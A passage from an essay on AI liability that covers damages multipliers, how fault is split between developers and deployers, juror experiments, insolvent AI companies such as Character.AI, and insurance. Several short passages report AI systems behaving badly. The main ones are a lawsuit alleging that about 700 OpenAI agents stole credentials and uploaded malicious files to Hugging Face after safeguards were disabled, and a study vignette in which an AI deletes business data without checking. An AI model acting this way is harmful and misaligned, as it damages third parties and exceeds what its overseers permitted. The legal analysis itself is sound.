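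The jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, about 5.7 times its share of the losses. Under the 1/p rule, that multiple would be right if Tesla paid for roughly 18% of the harm it was responsible for. There is no sign that the jury made this calculation, but the case shows how a company might escape liability. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, and the plaintiffs obtained it only after an expert they hired recovered it from the car. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

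No jury appears to have awarded damages against a chatbot maker yet. By June 2026, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had settled, and more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). When settlement terms are undisclosed, other companies learn little about what a similar failure would cost them.

### Who should set the multiplier?

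Sunstein and colleagues suggest that juries stop setting dollar amounts. Jurors would instead rate how outrageous the conduct was on a fixed scale, or rank it against a set of standard cases, and a table would convert the result into money. This would make awards more predictable, but it wouldn't make them deter much better, because a rating of outrage doesn't measure how likely the wrongdoer was to escape liability. An unremarkable failure would still get a low score even if it was hard to trace.

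Judges could set damages instead of juries. In *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform*, Hersch and Viscusi found that juries made 95% of 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million. Using a 1996 survey of state courts, they also found that juries were more likely than judges to award punitive damages, and that juries' awards were larger and less closely related to compensation. But judges and juries hear different kinds of cases, and Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found little difference between judges and juries using the same survey.

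Experiments avoid that problem. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found state judges less prone than jurors to mistakes about risk. Feigenson gives an example in which an airline skipped a $2,000 repair that would have prevented only $1,500 of expected harm. Punitive damages make no economic sense in this case, yet 84% of jurors awarded them, as did about 30% of some 90 judges. When the resulting crash killed 290 people, 69% of the judges awarded them. Judges do better than jurors, but they also react to the size of a disaster. Polinsky and Shavell found no clear evidence that judges had followed the 1/p rule in past decisions either.

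A legislature could set the multiplier in advance. So far, American states have mostly capped punitive damages instead. McMichael and Viscusi (2017), in *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, find that these caps reduce the size of punitive awards but not how often courts make them. These caps, like Florida's, weaken deterrence most where the tracing rate is lowest.

A schedule could instead set higher multipliers for harms that are harder to trace. For example, a company that keeps complete logs and lets outsiders audit them might pay double the loss, while one that keeps no usable logs might pay ten times the loss. The legislature would need studies of untraced injuries to choose the figures. The problems Craswell identified with a single multiplier would also persist within each band. But a company could read the schedule before deciding what to record, and a judge would only have to decide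 which band applies.

Legislatures may also have more constitutional freedom. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 statutory penalty against a railway that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, a ratio of about 114 to 1, and many courts still apply that case's more lenient test to statutory damages. But a company would surely challenge a statutory multiplier of 50, arguing that it amounts to punitive damages. Civil penalties are safer because a state that sues for every violation doesn't have to include the harm to absent victims in one person's award.

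Juries should probably decide what happened and what the victim lost, a legislature should set the bands, and judges should choose a band based on evidence of how often victims trace such harms. This system would need defending in public. Three-quarters of Chicago law students object to adjusting tax penalties for the chance of detection, so voters are unlikely to welcome a rule that makes a company pay more for an ordinary mistake that victims rarely trace than for an outrageous one that everybody can see.

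## Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Someone has to decide which company owes the total a judge sets. That was easy in the health-adviser case because one company trained and ran the model. Often the developer and the deployer are different companies, and Eastland reports that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent goes wrong.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that an accident's cost should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) similarly asked whether some companies should bear more responsibility for AI because they are better able to identify and reduce the risks.

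Suppose a developer trains the health adviser and licenses it to 40 hospitals. In one version of the case, the model misses a dangerous infection when patients describe it in unusual words. This injures 100 patients a year across all the hospitals. The developer could correct the flaw for $2 million a year, or each hospital could run its own second check for $200,000.

In the other version, the model is sound and passes doubtful cases to a nurse. One hospital switches this feature off to save $100,000 a year in wages, and ten of its patients are injured. The developer could prevent these injuries by monitoring how all 40 hospitals use the adviser, at $50,000 per hospital.

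| | Flaw in the model | Careless use of a sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cost of prevention by the developer | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of prevention by the hospitals | $8 million | $0.1 million |
| Who should pay | The developer | The careless hospital |

If the hospitals had to pay for the flaw, each would face $250,000 in damages and buy the $200,000 check. Patients would be just as safe, but prevention would cost four times as much as it needs to. If the developer had to pay for the harm caused by the careless hospital, it would not spend $2 million to avoid $1 million in damages. The hospital would keep its $100,000 saving while the harm to patients continued.

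In real cases, it is often less clear who should pay. If 30 of the 40 hospitals switched off the nurse's check, the cheapest solution might be for the developer to remove the option to do so. A hospital also can't guard against a flaw it doesn't know about, so perhaps the developer should pay even for a mistake the hospital could have caught cheaply.

### When contracts move the cost

In theory, it may not matter much which company the law holds liable. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain easily, they will agree on the cheapest solution whoever is legally responsible. If the law makes the hospitals pay for the flaw, they could spend $8 million on checks, or they could pay the developer an extra $3 million in fees to correct it and provide an indemnity, which is a promise to cover any remaining claims against them. The developer would make $1 million on the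 deal and the hospitals would save $5 million.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) leave the division of liability between developer and deployer largely to contract law, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate over the risk before anyone is hurt or settle afterwards.

But the hospitals will only ask for this deal if they know about the flaw. A small clinic may also have to accept the developer's standard terms, which could make it responsible for a model it can't inspect or retrain. The developer then has no reason to spend the $2 million. An indemnity can also make a hospital less careful, because a hospital that has been promised full cover has little reason to keep paying the nurse. And the promise is worth nothing if the company that made it goes bankrupt.

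Some lawmakers and campaigners want to void these clauses. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill on product liability that would void business contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to others. This would protect the clinic. But the law should still let a developer agree to cover its customers' claims, because a developer that does so keeps its reason to fix the model.

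None of these contracts binds the patient. She can sue either company, and the two of them can argue about the indemnity later.

### Two ways to divide $100,000

Nguyen and colleagues use an injury worth $100,000 to explain how American courts divide a payment. The victim is 1% at fault, defendant A is also 1% at fault, and defendant B is 98% at fault. Under the usual modern rule, the victim loses $1,000 for their own share and can claim $99,000. (Under an older rule that a few states keep, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing.)

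Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so A owes $1,000 and B owes $98,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from either. If A pays it all, A can normally recover $98,000 from B. The choice matters most when B has no money, because the victim bears B's $98,000 share under several liability and A bears it under joint and several liability. Some states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its share of the fault passes a threshold, such as 50%.

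Florida mostly uses several liability, so Tesla, which was one-third at fault for the Key Largo crash, owed only a third of the compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive uses joint and several liability when two companies are liable for the same damage, so the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

Under joint and several liability, a patient injured by the health adviser can collect all her damages from the hospital and leave it to recover the developer's share. This helps her even if both companies can pay, because she knows which hospital treated her but may never have heard of the developer.

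One objection is that a rich developer with 1% of the fault could end up paying for a hospital's carelessness. The developer might respond by supervising its customers, which would be useful if supervision is cheap. It might also stop selling to small clinics.

### Jurors who blame the AI

Under either rule, someone has to decide the percentages, and jurors may want to give part of the blame to the AI system, which can't pay anything. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 199 American participants recruited online, who each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data. The study has no separate developer. Its "deployer" is the company offering the AI system, and its "user" is the person who gives the system instructions.

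The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and they divided it again among the other three.
3. They learned the rules for dividing payment and made a final division, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

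Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both their cases, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system in at least one. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

People can disagree about where this blame should go in the second phase. Three participants first divided the leaked manuscript case in the same way, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then divided the fault as follows.

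| Second division | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant moved all of the AI system's 15% to the deployer. The second spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third gave the victim and the user more than a proportional share and reduced the deployer's share below its original 40%.

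If the standard is that the deployer should absorb all the blame, as an employer does for an employee, then blame moved to the victim or the user in 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI system. If a proportional spread is acceptable, the figure is 27%, based on 95 responses. The figures differ because they rest on different definitions of the problem, not because of statistical uncertainty.

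On a $100,000 loss, the victim could claim $90,000 under the first participant's division but only $75,000 under the third's. Under several liability, the amount the deployer owes would fall from $55,000 to $30,000, and the victim would have to seek the other $45,000 from a user who may not have it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The victim could then collect the full $75,000 from the deployer, which is still $15,000 less than the total claim under the first participant's division. The researchers accept that their proposal could burden smaller companies and slow innovation.

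One fear about such a rule is that jurors would invent a little fault to make a rich company pay. In the third phase, only 10 of 258 responses from participants who had learned a rule with a threshold crossed that threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but combined they raised the share of responses on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). However, the researchers didn't tell participants how much money anyone had. Real jurors aren't usually told either, but they would already know that a defendant like OpenAI is rich.

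The figures on shifting blame are less secure. Every participant had to remove the AI system in the second phase, so we can't tell how many would have changed their percentages if simply asked again. In two of the four cases, the researchers wrote the story so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, which makes it less surprising that some participants spared it. As in many of the punitive damages experiments, participants read brief summaries instead of seeing a trial. Because each case included only one AI company, the study can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer. A hospital might well get the blame that participants gave to the user, since it is the party closest to the patient.

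### California and the acts of an agent

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025) presented the bill, which Krell wrote, as a response to harms such as chatbots coaxing children into self-harm.

The section doesn't settle how the developer and deployer should divide payment. A developer can't defend itself by blaming the model, but a defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. It can also present evidence that another company was at fault, so a developer could argue that the hospital using its model was responsible.

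A lawsuit against OpenAI may show how much the section changes. On 29 September 2026, about seven weeks before California brought its own case, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued over the attack on Hugging Face. The group alleges that roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part, stealing credentials and uploading malicious files, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group says it had to divert work and resources to respond, and it wants an injunction against further unauthorised access.

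The complaint states that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, connects the case to the new section, which should prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted by themselves. But the group also alleges *knowing* access to Hugging Face's computers, and removing that defence doesn't prove what anybody knew. The group therefore alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", partly by disabling safeguards and giving the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. The section still allows OpenAI to argue that nobody foresaw the attack. The court won't have to divide responsibility between developer and deployer because OpenAI is both, as in Florida's suit.

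### Colorado and relative fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets a rule for dividing liability between developers and deployers, but only for discrimination. It covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. If such a decision breaks the state's existing discrimination laws, the court divides liability according to the developer's and deployer's relative fault. The bill creates no new joint and several liability.

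Suppose an employer's screening tool unlawfully rejects a job applicant, who loses $100,000, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the tool's developer. The developer owes $70,000 and the employer owes $30,000. But the developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. If the employer rejected applicants with software sold only for scheduling interviews, the developer owes nothing. This rule fits the cheapest-prevention argument fairly well, since the employer can avoid that misuse at no cost.

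The bill also voids agreements between the developer and the deployer that indemnify either company for its own discriminatory acts. An exception protects developers from uses they never intended, if they gave the deployer the required documentation. Both companies can still buy insurance. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the state dropped its earlier requirements for impact assessments and risk management, but the liability rules may lead companies to continue these practices.

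Colorado's notice requirements could matter as much as its division of fault. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a deployer must tell the people affected what role the AI system played and how to find out the system's name and developer. People who would never have suspected that an AI system was involved could then trace the decision to it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the law is due to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time.

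### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed different answers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

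The draft SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A third party such as Hugging Face has no contract with anyone involved and no chance to check the model, and the developer is usually best placed to stop a model from attacking strangers. The rule fits less well if a deployer has given an agent far more access than its task requires, because the deployer could have prevented the harm more easily. Letting the developer recover part of the payment from a careless deployer would solve that problem.

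The bill has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors say it would impose civil penalties and let states pass stronger laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Dividing a multiplier or a profit

A damages multiplier complicates the division because the developer and the deployer may have different chances of escaping payment. Suppose a developer is 80% responsible for a $100,000 injury and the hospital that deployed its system is 20% responsible. Patients collect the hospital's share for one injury in five, but they can prove the developer's part in only one in ten. Under several liability, the 1/p rule gives the developer a multiplier of 10 and the hospital a multiplier of 5.

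| | Share of the loss | Multiplier | Payment when a claim succeeds | Expected payment per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $80,000 | 10 | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| Hospital | $20,000 | 5 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

A single multiplier for both would be too low for the developer or too high for the hospital. Making the hospital jointly liable for the developer's multiplied payment would be even worse, since the hospital could then owe $900,000 for an injury that was mostly not its fault. American courts normally avoid this by setting punitive damages separately for each defendant.

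Joint and several liability, if limited to compensation, could reduce the developer's multiplier. A hospital that has paid a patient the full $100,000 has a reason to recover $80,000 from the developer, and it has the records and technical staff that the patient lacks. If hospitals always succeeded, the developer would pay for one injury in five instead of one in ten, and its multiplier would fall from ten to five.

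Disgorgement is easier to divide, because each company can give up its own gain. Suppose the developer saves $2 million by leaving the flaw uncorrected and passes $500,000 of that on to the hospitals through lower fees. The developer has then gained $1.5 million and the hospitals have gained $500,000. A judge who took $2 million from the developer and $500,000 from the hospitals would count the discount twice. In *Liu v. SEC*, the Supreme Court was wary of making one wrongdoer hand over another's profits, though it allowed an exception for partners in the same wrongdoing.

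Hospitals that didn't know about the flaw did nothing wrong and should probably keep their $500,000. The developer is still deterred because it loses everything it gained. In the careless-use case, the hospital gained $100,000 by switching off the nurse and the developer gained nothing, so only the hospital would have to pay. The judge can find these figures in the companies' accounts and doesn't need a jury to assign percentages of blame.

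### Models that anyone can download

Making developers pay is hardest to justify for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer can't see who uses the model, cut off a dangerous user or recall a faulty version. A small lab could face claims over products built by thousands of strangers.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would nevertheless make these developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm caused by any deployment or altered version of the model, for five years after release. The bill would exempt deployers, users and universities from the new liability, though ordinary negligence law would still apply. Colorado, by contrast, does not treat a company that makes a system available as the system's developer after an unconnected company changes what the system is meant to do.

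A general objection to strict liability is that it would inhibit innovation. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is convincing only if the developer collects most of the benefit of its product, which the developer of a free model does not.

When a developer can't control a model after release, its decisions before release matter more. It is the only party that can test the model before copies spread, and it chose to give up the power to correct mistakes later. If a test would have shown that the model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer could have prevented the harm far more cheaply than thousands of separate deployers could. But if a clinic retrains a sound model on bad data, the clinic should pay.

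Users who deliberately remove a model's safeguards are an intermediate case. The developer can foresee this, but may be able to prevent it only by removing the dangerous ability during training or by not publishing the model. Either step could eliminate most of the public benefit of the release, so making the developer pay is justified only if the expected harm exceeds that loss.

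## What happens when the company cannot pay?

Even when a court correctly divides a payment between developer and deployer, the victims can get nothing if the company that owes the money doesn't have it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this weakens deterrence as well as compensation, since a company treats any liability above its assets as if it equaled its assets.

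### A $500 million harm and a $50 million company

Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million disaster, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the safeguard is worth its cost. But a company worth $50 million can't lose more than $50 million, so it expects to pay only $1 million a year and leaves the safeguard out.

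| Company's assets | Expected payment per year | Installs a $2 million safeguard? | Installs a $9 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | No | No |
| $150 million | $3 million | Yes | No |
| $500 million | $10 million | Yes | Yes |

A company can be deterred even if it couldn't pay for the whole disaster. It would install the $2 million safeguard if it had more than $100 million in assets, but the victims would still go largely unpaid if a disaster happened for some other reason.

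A multiplier doesn't increase what a company pays once its assets run out. Multiplying the damages by ten would raise the award to $5 billion, but the company in the first row would still pay $50 million. Multipliers for hidden practices reach this limit soonest, because the whole sum falls due at once. If the memo about the health adviser had one chance in 50 of leaking, damages under the 1/p rule would be $500 million for $10 million of harm. A company worth $50 million could pay only that much, so its expected payment would again be just $1 million.

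Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a safeguard costs $800,000 a year and only halves the risk, from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the $50 million company would still have to pay after a disaster, so the safeguard would reduce its expected payment by $500,000 and the company wouldn't install it. Under negligence, installing the safeguard would free the company from liability and reduce its expected payment by $1 million, so it would install the safeguard. Negligence therefore has an advantage when companies are too poor to pay for all the harm they cause, provided the court can tell whether they took reasonable care.

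AI makes it easier for a poor company to do a lot of damage. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) points out that a startup with little money can offer automated legal advice to thousands of users. One systematic error could then cost those users far more than the startup owns.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

Some companies are judgment-proof because they are young, but others may deliberately make themselves so. A company worth $50 million can borrow $40 million against its assets and pay the money out to shareholders, leaving $10 million for anyone it injures later. A large company can also hand its dangerous work to a small one.

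Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the second tactic in industries that exposed workers to hazardous substances. The resulting diseases can take decades to appear, by which time a small firm may have closed. They compared industries by how hazardous the work was and estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. But a count of small firms is indirect evidence, because higher liability also changes costs and prices, which could attract small firms that intend to pay their claims.

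Akey and Appel (2020) have a better test in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic site. The parent now had to have run the polluting facility itself, rather than just controlled the subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed little for plants in their regions. Akey and Appel could compare those plants with plants whose parents had just gained protection. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each.

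Over the next five years, the plants with newly protected parents increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment barely changed, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries closest to insolvency, where a parent's protection matters most.

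Liability may still be useful against small companies. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Anna Alberini and David Austin, examines American states that made polluters strictly liable for hazardous waste. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases, although small firms may have specialised in riskier processes.

AI developers could use the same tactic as chemical plant owners by putting their riskiest agents into a subsidiary, or by licensing them to a startup with almost no assets. Joint and several liability would remove much of the advantage of doing this if the developer was also at fault.

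### Character.AI

Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families later sued too. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle several of these cases on undisclosed terms.

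On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

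The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, since the company would have been in trouble without them. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

Investors had valued Character.ai at $1 billion in 2023. At the bankruptcy auction in December 2026, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some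 of the company's intellectual property. A Delaware court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

Even this money won't all reach creditors. In August the company was losing $8–9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose more than $20 million between filing for bankruptcy and the planned completion of the sales on 31 December.

The fall from $1 billion to about $52 million limits what victims can collect, since they can get only what someone will pay for what is left of the company. Deterrence depends instead on what the owners can lose, which for a promising startup may be its whole $1 billion valuation. It weakens as a company declines, because owners who expect to lose everything anyway have little reason to pay for safeguards. Akey and Appel found something similar among polluters, where much of the effect came from parent companies near financial distress.

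Money can also leave a company before the victims sue. Two months before Garcia filed her case, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and hired its founders. Much of that money bought out the company's investors. Nothing indicates that anyone designed the deal to avoid lawsuits, but later victims usually can't make former shareholders return what they received.

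### Who gets paid first

American bankruptcy law ranks creditors. Lenders with security, such as a claim on the company's computers or patents, come first, up to the value of that security. The costs of the bankruptcy follow, including lawyers' fees, and then certain wages and taxes. Injured people normally come after all of these, as ordinary unsecured creditors alongside the company's suppliers. A family still waiting for a settlement payment when the company files has the same rank. (There is an exception for people hurt by drunk drivers, whose claims get priority.)

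Suppose the health-adviser company's assets sell for $50 million. Secured lenders take $20 million and the bankruptcy costs $5 million, which leaves $25 million. If injured patients and suppliers are owed $100 million in total, each receives 25 cents on the dollar, and a patient with a $100,000 loss gets $25,000.

In a liquidation, the Bankruptcy Code puts fines, penalties and "multiple, exemplary, or punitive damages" behind ordinary unsecured claims, except to the extent that they compensate for an actual financial loss. If a court had multiplied the same patient's damages by ten, awarding her another $900,000, she would still get $25,000. A Chapter 11 plan can treat these claims differently, but a creditor who votes against it must receive at least as much as in a liquidation. In the 1980s bankruptcy of A. H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, the court disallowed punitive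 damages altogether.

Ranking punitive damages below victims' compensation weakens deterrence only slightly, because the owners have already lost their investment. Paying punitive damages would only take money from other victims. Paying injured people before secured lenders would be more useful, because lenders would then have a reason to ask about safety before they lent. They would also charge more, and some sound companies would find it harder to borrow.

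Victims who trace their injuries late are in the worst position. Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Creditors could then claim a share of the sale price but couldn't pursue the buyer. The original contract with Smirks and Pangs, for an earlier bid of $10 million, also required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Selling the assets free of claims should raise the price, which helps the victims who have already come forward. Someone who connects an old injury to the chatbot in 2029 may find no money left.

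### What insurance does to care

Liability insurance could pay victims when a company can't, but the companies least able to cover the harm they cause have the least reason to buy it. The $50 million company without its safeguard would pay at least $10 million a year for a policy covering the full $500 million, while its expected payout without insurance is $1 million a year. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

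If the law requires the company to insure, the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check for the safeguard. If it can, it will charge about $10 million without the safeguard and much less with it, so the company installs it for $2 million. If it can't, it has to charge the same either way, so the company saves $2 million by leaving the safeguard out, and the insurer pays if the disaster happens.

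Insurance can even make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, the $50 million company would still spend $500,000 a year to remove a risk that costs it $1 million. With full cover at a fixed premium, it would spend nothing. A deductible reduces this problem by keeping the company's own money at risk. The company would pay the first $50 million, and the policy would pay the other $450 million.

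An insurer can easily check some of an AI company's safeguards. It can refuse to cover an AI health adviser unless a nurse reviews doubtful cases, or require complete logs and prompt incident reports. But it can't easily check how seriously the engineers take a worrying test result. Amir and colleagues suggest tying premiums for AI legal services to measured performance. That should work for mistakes that happen every week, but would be much less useful for a disaster with a 2% annual chance, since most companies would have no such disaster on record however careless they were.

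### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for the lawsuits it could face. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. This self-insurance keeps a company's own money at risk, which helps deterrence. But it does not increase the total available to victims, and the company may spend the reserve in a bad year.

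Insurers hesitate to cover AI because they have little data on past losses and fear very large ones. One faulty model could produce thousands of claims against hundreds of policyholders in the same month, whereas a faulty car usually injures a few people at a time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI. EconoFact notes that exclusions can be hard to apply when nobody can prove whether AI was involved, for instance in a cyberattack.

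Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses caused by errors by chatbots and other AI tools. According to EconoFact, most of the new AI policies are fairly limited, and many cover risks that older policies may already have included. They could help a hospital that deploys an AI health adviser, but none comes close to covering a developer against a disaster costing billions.

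California, New York, Illinois, Florida and some other states generally forbid companies to insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, though Florida allows cover for a company that is liable only because of what an employee did. Judges reason that insurance would let wrongdoers escape punishment and make other policyholders pay through higher premiums. Some states allow the cover, and large companies can sometimes buy it offshore.

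The ban makes sense for deliberate wrongdoing, such as programming the health adviser to frighten healthy people into buying tests. It is harder to defend when a court uses a multiplier only because most injuries go untraced. The extra payment then replaces ordinary compensation that the company avoided paying for the untraced injuries, and a well-informed insurer could include its expected cost in the premium. Without insurance, a small company may be unable to pay it.

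### Making sure that someone can pay

A legislature could require AI companies to buy insurance, as most American states require of car owners. It could instead require the companies to hold a minimum level of assets, or make parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that either requirement can improve safety but can also shut out companies with few assets whose products would be worth having. Minimum asset requirements are less selective than compulsory insurance. Shavell (1986) gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but, because accidents are rare, causes only about $100,000 on average. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who was willing and able to pay the $100,000. Compulsory insurance would let that owner operate.

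Compulsory insurance looks like the better choice for the health adviser, because injuries are frequent enough for insurers to learn what they cost and the main safeguard is easy to check. It works badly where insurers can't judge how careful a developer is or won't sell the cover at all. If they won't sell it, a legal duty to insure in effect bans the product, even if the legislature didn't intend that.

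Parent-company liability doesn't require an insurance market. Akey and Appel's results suggest that it would make a difference, at least where the parent controls the subsidiary's spending on safety. Shavell's condition is that the additional company must have assets at stake and be able to control what the injurer does. A parent that owns and directs an AI lab meets this condition, but a pension fund with 1% of the shares doesn't, and making such investors pay would mostly make it harder to raise money. Google's position in the Character.AI cases was in between, since it had licensed Character.AI's technology but didn't own the company. A judge refused in 2025 to dismiss Garcia's claims against Google, but the case settled before a court decided whether Google was liable.

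Regulation can also help, because a regulator can require a safeguard before release, whatever the company is worth. Shavell objects that the regulator has to know which safeguard to require, and that a company that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining harm.

### Should the law limit what a developer owes?

Some proposals would reduce liability instead of securing payment. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability when their models contribute to a very large disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or destroys $1 billion of property. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published reports on its safety practices. The bill does not appear to have become law.

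There is a reasonable case for limiting liability. A company worth $50 million can't pay a $1 billion judgment anyway, so capping its liability at $50 million barely reduces what victims receive and doesn't weaken deterrence. Insurers that would refuse an unlimited risk may cover a fixed maximum. And if a developer captures only a small part of its model's benefit, unlimited liability could keep a valuable product off the market.

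But the Illinois bill would help the richest developers most, because they are the ones who could pay. Suppose a company with enough assets to cover the damage has a 1% annual chance of causing a $2 billion disaster through ordinary carelessness. With full liability, it expects to pay $20 million a year, and it will spend up to that much on prevention. A $1 billion cap would halve that figure to $10 million. The Illinois bill would reduce it to zero, unless a court found the company reckless. The bill would also create an absurd threshold, since a careless developer could owe $900 million for a disaster that destroyed $900 million of property and nothing for one that destroyed $1.1 billion.

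A liability cap removes a developer's financial reason to install some safeguards, even if the developer must publish safety reports to qualify for it. Publishing a report costs far less than a serious safeguard, and a developer could qualify by accurately describing weak precautions. A cap is easier to justify if the company must hold insurance or assets up to the full capped amount, as American nuclear operators must for part of their liability, and if a regulator can require the safeguards that the company no longer has a financial reason to install.

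## How can harm spread over millions of people be priced?

Diffuse harm is small for each person but large in total, and a company that causes it can pay nothing even if it has plenty of money. Suppose a company secretly tunes its AI shopping assistant to favour products that earn the company a commission, and the assistant's five million users overpay by an average of $20 each a year. The total loss is $100 million a year, ten times the annual harm in the health-adviser case, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $20.

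American law offers a partial answer in the class action, which lets one person sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. But many companies' terms of service forbid customers to join one. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced such a term against a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on "free" phones.

Another obstacle is that the assistant's users would have to prove what they would have bought on honest advice. A federal court may also decide that a mistake didn't injure someone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses.

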